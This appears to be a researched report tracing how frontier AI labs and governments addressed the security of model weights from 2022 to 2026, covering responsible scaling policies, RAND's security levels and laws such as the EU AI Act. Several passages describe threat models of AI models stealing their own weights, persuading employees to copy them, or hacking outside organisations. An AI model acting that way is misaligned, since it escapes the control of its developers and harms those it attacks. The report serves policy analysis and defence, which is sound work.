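The policy also outlined the controls Anthropic would introduce for ASL-3. Staff would use the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and the company would set up decoy systems to expose intruders. A dedicated team would test its defences, including those against insiders. Anthropic would restrict knowledge of its training methods to people who needed it, which would help protect algorithmic secrets as well as weights. It also promised to require similar security from the companies that distributed its models, which partly addressed Ladish and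 Heim's worry about attacks through suppliers.

If Anthropic's security was not ready in time, it promised to pause. It would test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so a model that became dangerous at $6C$ of effective compute would trigger the warning at $C$. In the worst case, a test takes place just before $C$ and finds nothing. The next one comes just before $4C$, and

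$$\frac{4C}{6C}=\frac{2}{3},$$

so the model would still have only two-thirds of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. This works only if Anthropic has estimated the margin correctly, and it acknowledged that its tests were at an early stage.

Once a test triggered the warning, Anthropic could resume training only if it had the ASL-3 security in place or further analysis showed that the test had been too cautious. None of the forum essays had been able to make further progress conditional on security. If the model had already passed the real threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause.

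Anthropic's policy included an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic could then substantially loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments and explaining its decision to the public as far as possible. But a state might become able to do this by stealing a model, so a security failure could help create the emergency that justified weaker rules.

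Anthropic's ideas for ASL-4 were much closer to what the essays had asked for. Theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even with help from many employees and the model itself. This might require secure rooms like those DasSarma had described, software protection fit for top-secret material, and confidential computing. Anthropic expected to need new security research and several years of planning. It called all this a guess, and promised only to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model and to settle the safeguards before going further. In 2023 it had not committed to any particular defence against states beyond making theft expensive.

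### What ARC Evals asked for

Anthropic credited the general approach to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and became METR in December 2023. A week after Anthropic's policy came out, the group explained its own view in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted a developer to say which abilities would be too dangerous for its present safeguards, how it would test for them and whether it would pause if it found them. It also wanted outsiders to be able to see whether the developer kept its word.

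ARC Evals gave the example of a model that could help someone make biological weapons. Before building one, a developer would need security strong enough to be confident that no malicious person or group could steal the weights. ARC Evals said a developer that already had such a model without that security should protect the weights as well as it could, and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough. But it also wrote that a developer could continue offering such a model if the developer prevented misuse and theft by terrorists. ARC Evals did not make clear whether security also had to stop a state that wanted biological weapons.

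ARC Evals explicitly mentioned states in a second example, about AI systems that could gather resources and copy themselves. It worried that a rogue state or terrorist group might release such a system to cause as much disruption as possible, and that the system might even steal its own weights. If a model gained this ability before adequate defences were in place, the developer might have to confine it to extremely secure settings or stop development. For AI that could cause human extinction or automate AI research, METR thought the necessary protection might be very far away, and that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

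ARC Evals allowed for the possibility that careful developers would fall behind. A developer that had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation, might in some circumstances continue development because its competitors' progress was too dangerous. It would then have to tell its employees, board and government that its own work was no longer safe. This would require honesty about the decision but would not protect the weights of the developer's later models. ARC Evals considered voluntary policies insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation.

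### OpenAI and its "relevant actors"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, has a different structure. It rates models from "low" to "critical" in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Each model gets one score before safeguards and one after. Security requirements depend on the score before safeguards, which is sensible because someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards.

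OpenAI required stronger security when a model reached "high" in any of the four areas, or when it forecast that a model would. For example, a model would rate "high" if it enabled someone with basic training in biology to create a biological threat, or if, without human help, it could find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them. OpenAI promised that by the time a model reached that level, it would have security designed to prevent anyone from getting around its safeguards by taking the model. It wrote that this "might require" limiting access to a short list of named people, or running the model only in restricted environments.

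OpenAI did not say how strong an attacker it meant to resist. In one example, a very persuasive model needs protection from "relevant actors", probably including foreign disinformation groups. In another, a model likely to become "critical" in hacking needs protection from "all newly relevant actors". OpenAI excluded no attackers, so its promise could be broader than Anthropic's, but outsiders could not tell whether it covered an attack by, say, Russian intelligence. OpenAI's security team would both make the security improvements and assess them.

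OpenAI was equally unclear about the consequences of poor security. It promised not to release a model that scored above "medium" after safeguards, and not to develop one further if it scored above "high", but it made no such rule about security. Weak defences against theft might in principle raise the score after safeguards, because OpenAI counted containment among its safeguards. But the example tests mostly concerned what a model could do or persuade people to do, not how easily an outside spy could copy it. A model might therefore score "medium" after safeguards while the security work was behind schedule, and OpenAI did not say whether it would hold that model back.

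OpenAI considered that a model might steal its own weights, and would rate it "critical" in autonomy if it could do so "under current prevailing security". The rating therefore depends partly on the lab's defenses, since better security could prevent the same model from escaping. OpenAI's draft tests included checking whether a model could persuade an employee to copy the weights to a new location.

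In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the policy and found it better than expected, but called it very vague in several places and thought some thresholds were too high. The security promise is particularly vague.

### Shared people, and the essays' possible influence

The main essays came before all three company documents and could have influenced them, but the timing alone is weak evidence that they did. OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights private since 2020, two years before Ladish and Heim wrote, and the LLaMA leak also came before the policies.

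The most direct personal connection is at Anthropic, where the part-time security team in 2022 consisted of Ladish, who co-wrote that year's essay, and Ben Mann, who reviewed it. The essay, or the thinking behind it, plausibly influenced Anthropic's early approach to security. However, Ladish left in 2022, and the essay may have reflected what Anthropic's staff already believed.

The connection through Paul Christiano, one of the researchers whose ideas lay behind Karnofsky's essays, is better documented. METR credited Christiano with much of the content of its proposal and thanked Karnofsky for help with its framing and language. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. Some of the people behind the strategy essays therefore helped shape the policy that made security a condition of further training. This does not show that the essays themselves had any effect, because Christiano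 could advise a company whether or not anyone there had read them.

Muehlhauser may also have had some influence. He was on Anthropic's board when he published his policy ideas that April, and the company's policy required the board to approve any changes. But there is no public record that he pressed the company on security.

Anthropic's security commitments also drew on RAND's study before its publication, and the company named Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs among the study's authors. The final report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), acknowledges help from Heim, Karnofsky and others with editing, reviewing or strategic thinking. Heim thus plausibly influenced Anthropic indirectly, but the report does not date anyone's help, and Heim may have contributed after Anthropic had written its policy.

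OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing scaling policies and linked to ARC Evals' explanation of them, so it knew of the ARC Evals proposal. It did not mention any of the essays or their authors, and there is no documentary evidence that the Ladish and Heim essay influenced its framework. Anthropic did not cite the essay in its July post or its policy either. Companies rarely cite forum posts in such documents, so the lack of citations is only weak evidence against influence.

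### Similar words, different threats

Ladish and Heim feared that incautious or malicious people would get hold of AGI, and Anthropic similarly warned about a "malicious or careless actor" deploying a stolen model. Anthropic also said that one possible sign of an ASL-4 model was that its weights would greatly help a malicious AI programme, which resembles the essays' concern that theft could undermine a developer's lead.

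Ladish and Heim's essay focused on state attackers, whereas Anthropic's first substantial commitment mainly concerned non-state attackers. They also considered background checks essential, but Anthropic's summary of its security measures does not mention such checks. If Anthropic based its security plan on the essay, it left out some of the essay's main points.

Anthropic wanted its staff training to encourage a "security mindset", a phrase that Ladish and Heim had also used. But Anthropic used it in connection with strong passwords and correct settings, which is much closer to ordinary security training than to what Ladish and Heim meant.

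Two-party control also resembles the M-out-of-N approval rule that a former technology worker had proposed on LessWrong. Anthropic and the former worker probably both took the idea from the technology industry, since Anthropic wrote that major technology companies already used two-party control widely. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that by February 2024 Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had extensive experience at Google. Clinton was already at Anthropic when he answered the expert survey in spring 2023. He and his colleagues could well have brought such practices with them, although Anthropic did not say who had proposed them.

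### Business and government pressure

Commercial self-interest explains much of what the companies promised. Anthropic treated weights as "core intellectual property" even at ASL-2, where it did not think possessing the model was in itself a significant danger. In his 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that companies had enough incentive to reach RAND's third security level, meant to stop well-resourced attackers other than states, and that some might reach the fourth. He did not expect them to reach the fifth, which he thought might cost a third of a company's budget. Anthropic's main promise for ASL-3 roughly matches the third level, so a company could have made it for business reasons alone.

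Ladish explained the limits of that incentive in his interview with AXRP. He thought OpenAI would survive the theft of GPT-4's weights, because a thief would still lack much of the engineering skill needed to train the next model. Start-ups usually neglect security because they are more likely to fail for lack of customers than because of a hack. This makes Anthropic's promise to pause harder to explain as ordinary business caution, since a company protecting its property has no obvious reason to stop training a valuable model until it can secure the model. That part of the policy closely follows ARC Evals' proposal.

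Customers and investors may have influenced the companies' security commitments. Anthropic planned to comply with SOC 2, a security audit that business customers often require of their suppliers. But neither company wrote that customers or investors had asked for its commitments.

There is even less evidence that the LLaMA leak influenced the policies. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* mentions the leak, but neither company's policy does. The leak may have made security more urgent to company managers, but nothing in the policies shows that it did.

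Government influence is much better documented. In July 2023, both companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety and security, which were announced at the White House. Anthropic described its ASL-2 security measures as going beyond those commitments, and OpenAI presented its framework as one way of fulfilling them. In an October update for the British government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) had already reported on its progress and on the framework it was developing.

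However, Anthropic had also influenced the governments that were pressing it. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) said the company had been pleased to "advocate for and join" the White House commitments. *Security controls including securing model weights*, its answer to the British government, called Anthropic a "consistent advocate" of stronger cybersecurity at frontier labs. A company that wants to spend more on security has good reason to ask for rules that also bind its competitors, so Anthropic may have been seeking some of the pressure it later cited as a reason for its policy.

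## Security of model weights in government commitments and law

On 21 July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and five other companies promised the White House that they would protect the weights of their next models. By the end of October, the US government had ordered developers to report how they protected weights, and the British government had published a list of security practices for labs. All three documents appeared within 18 months of Ladish and Heim's essay, but none required labs to be able to keep out state attackers.

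### The promises of July 2023

The other five companies were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Inflection. The agreement, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In the third, the companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property" and limit access to staff who needed them for their jobs. They also agreed to store and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" and run a programme to detect insider threats.

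The promise applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and it named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models. OpenAI could therefore have left GPT-4's weights poorly protected without breaking it. The promise also covered only "unreleased" weights, so Meta could sign it three days after publishing the weights of Llama 2 and continue to publish weights.

The agreement mentions cyber threats and insiders but not state attackers, and the phrase "appropriately secure" is vague. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. According to the Associated Press story *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (PBS, 2023), some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments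 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies made the same promise about weights in September.

### A duty to report

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from anyone developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Developers had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to describe how they protected training runs against "sophisticated threats". Companies could not simply decline to report, because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

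Until the Secretary chose other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Training GPT-3 had taken

$$3{,}640 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, so the threshold was about 320 times higher. For models trained mainly on biological sequences it was only $10^{23}$, which a training run the size of GPT-3's would have passed. Owners of computing clusters that could perform $10^{20}$ operations per second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach $10^{26}$ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

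A company that truthfully reported weak security would have met this requirement. Still, the reports would have given officials a description of each lab's defences, which Ladish and Heim's readers lacked. "Sophisticated threats" presumably included states. A neighbouring passage of the order explicitly mentions foreign hackers, but it concerns foreigners who rent American cloud computers to train models, not the theft of weights.

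### Britain's menu of practices

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, just before the country's AI Safety Summit. Its security chapter describes eight groups of practices. A lab would hold its suppliers to its own security standards, keep track of its models and data, screen staff according to their roles, and make its board responsible for protective security. The chapter also suggests identifying threats, which "may include terrorism or hostile state threats".

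This was the only one of the three 2023 texts to mention hostile states when discussing how to protect a lab, and it did so in passing. The British government also came closest to the essays' reasoning, warning that a thief might take a model before the developer had applied important safeguards, and that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if someone stole it.

The paper had no legal force. The government called it a potential menu and said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". Six companies published their own safety policies alongside it, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A later British code on AI cyber security, also voluntary, called for developers to give confidential weights "proportionate protection", according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber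 security* (2025).

### How the demand reached officials

The ideas in the essays could have reached officials through *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper published in the same month as the White House commitments. It argued that governments would have to regulate the most capable models because companies could not be relied on to regulate themselves. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and GovAI, and they thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Heim for comments.

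Anderljung and colleagues treated theft as part of what they called the proliferation problem. A dangerous model can spread because its developer publishes it, others reproduce it or somebody steals it. LLaMA had taken about a week to spread. Models can be stolen before release, so a government that examines them only at release may be too late. The paper therefore suggested that the riskiest projects might need a licence for development as well as release, and that this licence could require enough security to prevent theft.

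Anderljung and colleagues compared this with the American rules on dangerous germs and toxins. Most people who hold such material must register with the government, undergo a security risk assessment and accept inspections. They did not think existing AI models justified a licence. They worried that regulation might protect large companies from competition, and suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

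Parts of the official texts resemble the white paper. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to report to regulators, and the executive order required this. They estimated in a footnote that $10^{26}$ operations was more computation than anyone had yet used to train a model, and the order used the same number. The July commitments also applied only to models beyond the current frontier, which Ee and O'Brien considered notable in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

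The resemblance is weaker on security itself. The white paper's list of standards has one line on adopting "state-of-the-art security measures", whereas the commitments specify limits on access and a programme against insider threats. The paper was also published in July, too late to have started the talks with the companies, since Vice President Harris had met the heads of leading labs in May. But its authors had held a workshop on a draft, and several of them worked for companies that signed the commitments, so the ideas could have spread before the paper was published.

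The evidence of a link to the executive order is stronger. The white paper quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who wanted a licensing regime with "certain guarantees of security" before companies deployed large models. Matheny had worked in the Biden White House until 2022. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. This connects the order to the people and funding behind the essays, but it does not show who proposed the clause on weights, or that anyone involved had Ladish and Heim's essay in mind.

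Jade Leung, one of the white paper's main authors, later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Her appointment came after all three texts, so it is not evidence of how officials came to write them.

Officials also had their own reasons to worry about theft. Chinese hackers had taken data on the F-35 in 2007, and the executive order builds on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama declared in April 2015. The British paper refers labs to existing guidance from the country's cyber security and protective security agencies, and cites the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers reached many organisations through one software supplier. The phrase "core intellectual property" is trade-secret language that a government could also have used about jet engines.

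These older worries are enough to explain why governments wanted AI companies to guard their technology, but they do not so easily explain why officials singled out weights or chose a threshold measured in training operations. Those details required advice from people who knew how labs built models, and in 2023 many such advisers worked at the labs or in the circle around GovAI, RAND and Open Philanthropy. This circle is therefore more likely to have shaped the details than to have created the concern.

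### From orders to invitations in the United States

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That ended the federal duty to report on the protection of weights less than 15 months after it began. Another order that week, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, required three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to help write an action plan. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies work with American developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders, but it didn't require developers to meet a particular level of security.

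In the final days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, much as Muehlhauser had suggested in 2023. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

Concern about China continued after these measures. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, wrote that the best American models were vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, and that it could take years even to develop the option to secure some weights against states. It wanted the National Security Agency to explore how to make the highest levels of security achievable for companies. It also proposed government-funded research on secure APIs, as Brundage had.

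In June 2026 Trump signed two documents on the subject. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that developers could decline to take part, and that a federal store of sensitive details about models could become a target. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the handling of model weights was among the questions still to be settled. If a company handed over its weights for testing, another copy would need protection.

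The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days later, deals with theft more directly. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks with a company, help vet its staff and help strengthen its data centres. They may also join security research that companies cannot do alone. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the aim as protecting frontier models from foreign adversaries.

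This is close to the help that a LessWrong reader in 2022 thought a lab would need, and that RAND considered necessary for its highest security level. A government can vet staff much more easily than a company can. But labs can refuse the help if they find it intrusive, and the memorandum sets no level of protection for those that accept.

The same memorandum orders American intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI technologies, from chips to models and applications. Although it doesn't mention stealing weights, it confirms Ladish and Heim's expectation that at least one powerful state would come to see other countries' AI as an important target for its spies.

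The administration was sometimes willing to compel a company to act. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Suspending access controlled who could use the model but would not have stopped anyone from copying it.

### A standard in Europe, a plan in California

The European Union was the first of these governments to legally require developers to protect frontier models. Since August 2025, Article 55 of its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. A developer with inadequate security breaks the law even if it has described that security accurately.

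The Act does not define "adequate", but the EU's code of practice for these models gives some detail on what it means. Developers who sign the code must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others they expect. Signatories therefore decide whether to include states, though a developer of an obviously valuable model would struggle to explain why it did not expect states to be interested. The code addresses risks similar to those in the essays; ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* mentions loss of control and easier development of chemical or biological weapons. Signing is optional, and as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, a company can show in other ways that it meets the Act.

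Enforcement began a year after the duty. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over once turnover exceeds

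$$\frac{15\ \text{million}}{0.03} = 500\ \text{million euros},$$

and a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could owe up to 600 million. For a large lab, this is enough to make good security cheaper than a finding of serious neglect, provided that regulators can recognise neglect when they see it.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In one group of requests, the office asked how developers protected their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent a separate group, about training data and copyright, to more than 30 companies.

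It is unclear how much a developer risked by not answering the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding in general, but also writes that nobody has to answer a simple one, at least for some AI systems. A false or misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can examine the model itself.

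In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models hacked into outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These incidents, rather than foreign spying, seem to have prompted the requests. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, though some legal experts doubted that the Act covered the incidents. Some of the defences that contain a model, such as control over outgoing connections, also protect it from theft, so an inquiry into containment may improve protection against theft.

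California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised copying by insiders or outsiders. It uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations as Biden's order. A developer must follow its own framework and can be fined up to 1 million dollars for a violation, but the law sets no minimum standard for the security measures in it. This gives developers a reason to promise less, since each extra commitment is another one they could be penalised for breaking. Customers and journalists can still compare the published frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on safety plans that developers write themselves.

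### What became of the requests

By December 2026, governments had dealt with the main requests of 2022 and 2023 as follows.

| Request | Government response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strong security for frontier models | "Adequate" protection under the EU's AI Act | Binding in the EU |
| Disclosure of how labs protect weights | Reports to the US government from 2023; public frameworks in California from 2026 | Federal duty dropped; binding in California |
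| Government help with security research and staff vetting | Partnerships under the US memorandum of June 2026 | Voluntary |
| Screening of staff and suppliers | Britain's list of practices | Voluntary |
| Export controls on weights | US rule of January 2025 | Dropped |
| A licence to train frontier models, with security as a condition | None in the US, the UK or the EU | Never adopted |

Ladish and Heim mainly asked for security that could withstand attacks by a state. No government had explicitly required this of AI labs by law. EU regulators could still decide that protection is inadequate if it fails against a state attacker, but they had not publicly done so.

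## How well labs were protected after 2023

When Ladish and Heim published their essay in 2022, there was no common scale for judging a lab's defences. RAND published one in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic published a fairly detailed account of its security, and in 2026 a task force drafted a standard for the top of RAND's scale. This evidence supports the claim that labs' security was weaker than the stakes required, though nearly all of it comes from the companies or from people close to them.

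### RAND's five levels

RAND published a short interim report in 2023 and the full study a year later. For the full study, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and four more had previously. Six were government security specialists. The study was therefore well informed about the labs but not entirely independent of them.

RAND's researchers listed a method of attack if they found a real case of it, if several experts knew of it from secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear. The experts then helped score how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it was meant to block, then adjusted the levels over several rounds of discussion.

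| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | – |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | 2 |
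| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving customers | 8 |

RAND wanted more layers at the higher levels because strong attackers may hold many zero-days. If an attacker can get through any one layer with probability $p$, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all $k$ is $p^k$. For $p = 50\%$, the chance of getting through two, four and eight layers is 25, 6 and 0.4 per cent. For $p = 90\%$, it is 81, 66 and 43 per cent. Eight layers therefore protect much less against a state that can usually defeat any single one. They protect even less if they share a weakness, such as an administrator who controls several of them.

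RAND is also more cautious about its highest level, SL5. It says an SL4 system can "likely thwart" most of the operations in its class, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of those in its own. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's best operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, a limit others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

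In its study, RAND listed eight urgent measures, including storing the weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access, watching for insider threats and hiring outsiders to stage realistic attacks. It thought a lab could complete most of them within about a year, and wrote that frontier labs had not yet comprehensively implemented them. RAND was in a good position to know, because it had interviewed eight senior security staff at those labs. But it named no company, and its statement could apply to a lab that had nearly finished or one that had barely begun.

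### Two former insiders

In February 2024, when only RAND's interim report was out, Ladish gave a more specific estimate in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His "informed guess" was that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with considerable differences between companies. If so, they could stop most opportunistic criminals but could not reliably stop a well-resourced gang, let alone a state. Ladish no longer worked at Anthropic, so he was estimating from outside, though he still knew people inside.

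Ladish said that Anthropic planned to soon double its security team of a few dozen people. The team's growth since 2022 is impressive, but headcount reflects a company's effort, not which attackers it can stop.

Ladish also thought SL4 would not be enough. It might protect a company that was number 400 on China's list of targets, because China would not use its best tools against it, but he expected the leading AI companies to be near the top of such lists. The level of security a lab needs therefore depends partly on how highly a foreign government ranks it as a target, which the lab cannot see and which can change quickly.

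Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was harsher in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, writing that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought. He worried about algorithmic secrets as well as weights, because he thought the labs were already discovering the methods that would lead to AGI, and spies could steal those methods before AGI was built. He expected that only government involvement could eventually provide enough protection. Aschenbrenner and Ladish had worked at different companies and reached similar conclusions, which makes each account somewhat more credible. But both were trying to persuade people to act, and neither could publish the details readers would have needed to check their claims.

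### Anthropic's stronger standard

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. The security half of the standard involved more than 100 controls. Anthropic said many of them, such as letting company computers run only approved software, were established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

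Anthropic also limited how much data could leave the systems that held the weights, a control it considered more unusual. The limits were still preliminary and, by the company's own account, not yet low enough to make it very hard for an intruder already deep in its systems to remove the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic expected to lower them to that point over time. But setting up the limits had already forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect intruders.

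Anthropic's standard covers criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It covers state hackers only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as the ten or so state-backed or similarly equipped groups that Anthropic had already excluded in 2023. The 2025 controls probably make attacks more expensive for states, but the standard no longer requires, as the first policy did, that a targeted attack involve "significant expense".

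Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. This is plausible for weapons, because a model that helps someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon may offer little to a government with its own weapons laboratories. But the justification does not address the concern in the 2022 essays that a state might steal a model to catch up in AI.

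Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, meaning employees who have no access, even temporarily, to the systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it and are therefore best placed to steal a model. Until that month, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision, but ASL-3 falls short of RAND's SL3 on this point, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders.

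Anthropic also applied its two-party control to these employees, which makes theft harder for a single dishonest employee. It still listed better protection against sophisticated insiders among its next steps.

The company had planned to assign between 5 and 10 per cent of its employees to security, and reported 5.2 per cent. It met the target narrowly, and by a generous count that included "security-adjacent roles". It said its remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Every large organisation has some exceptions and bypasses, but an attacker needs only one, and a list of 100 controls does not show where they are.

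### The policy of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier plans for ASL-4 and made SL4 a recommendation to the whole industry. GovAI noted that the new version also removed the promise to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry and its own promises differ most for the most dangerous models. For a model that could help a moderately resourced team of experts create a new biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommended that the industry adopt security of roughly SL4, while it promised that its own protections would be at least as strong as ASL-3.

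A second threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. For such models, Anthropic recommended that developers be able to argue convincingly that not even a top state could cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It thought this would again require roughly SL4. But RAND designed SL4 to defend against a state's standard operations. A model that doubled the speed of AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which calls for SL5 under RAND's definitions. Anthropic's recommendation did exempt developers from defending against states that had joined a credible international safety regime, so a treaty could make a lower level sufficient.

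Instead of promising to reach SL4, Anthropic committed to completing research projects on "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". It also planned to keep central records of all important work on its models and have AI search them for signs of spying. In its announcement, Anthropic quoted RAND's finding that SL5 was not currently possible. It argued that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

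That is a fair defence against the charge of dishonesty, but anyone making it concedes that the company might have dangerous models before it could protect them from states. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promised to make good arguments for safety but would itself decide which were good. He thought this left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it considered a pause appropriate, which is much weaker than the earlier obligation.

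By 2 April Anthropic had chosen two research projects. One was a mock-up of a secure research environment, and the other was "provable inference", presumably a way of proving that a server's output came from running the model, which would make it harder for a thief to disguise weights as answers. In May the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September 2026 because it wanted the same people to work on ordinary improvements across its systems. It aimed to finish "a strong majority" of those improvements by July 2027. Anthropic also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

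Addressing ordinary weaknesses first may well have been right, since a spy will use an unpatched laptop if there is one. But it meant that the work aimed most directly at top state attackers fell behind schedule. By contrast, Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the company completed a project on testing its safeguards against misuse almost three months early, on 6 October 2026.

### What the developers claimed, and who checked

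Google DeepMind had run into the same problem a year before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels to recommend about SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. Google DeepMind stressed that the whole field would have to adopt the highest of these levels. SL2 for biological weapons is lower than the level Anthropic activated three months later, so the two companies disagreed about how much protection a similar danger required.

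| Developer | Date | Claimed protection | Attackers covered | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Promised security against theft for models rated "high" or above | Unspecified "relevant actors" | OpenAI's own security team |
| Most labs, by Ladish's guess | February 2024 | Between SL2 and SL3 | Most opportunistic criminals | Nobody |
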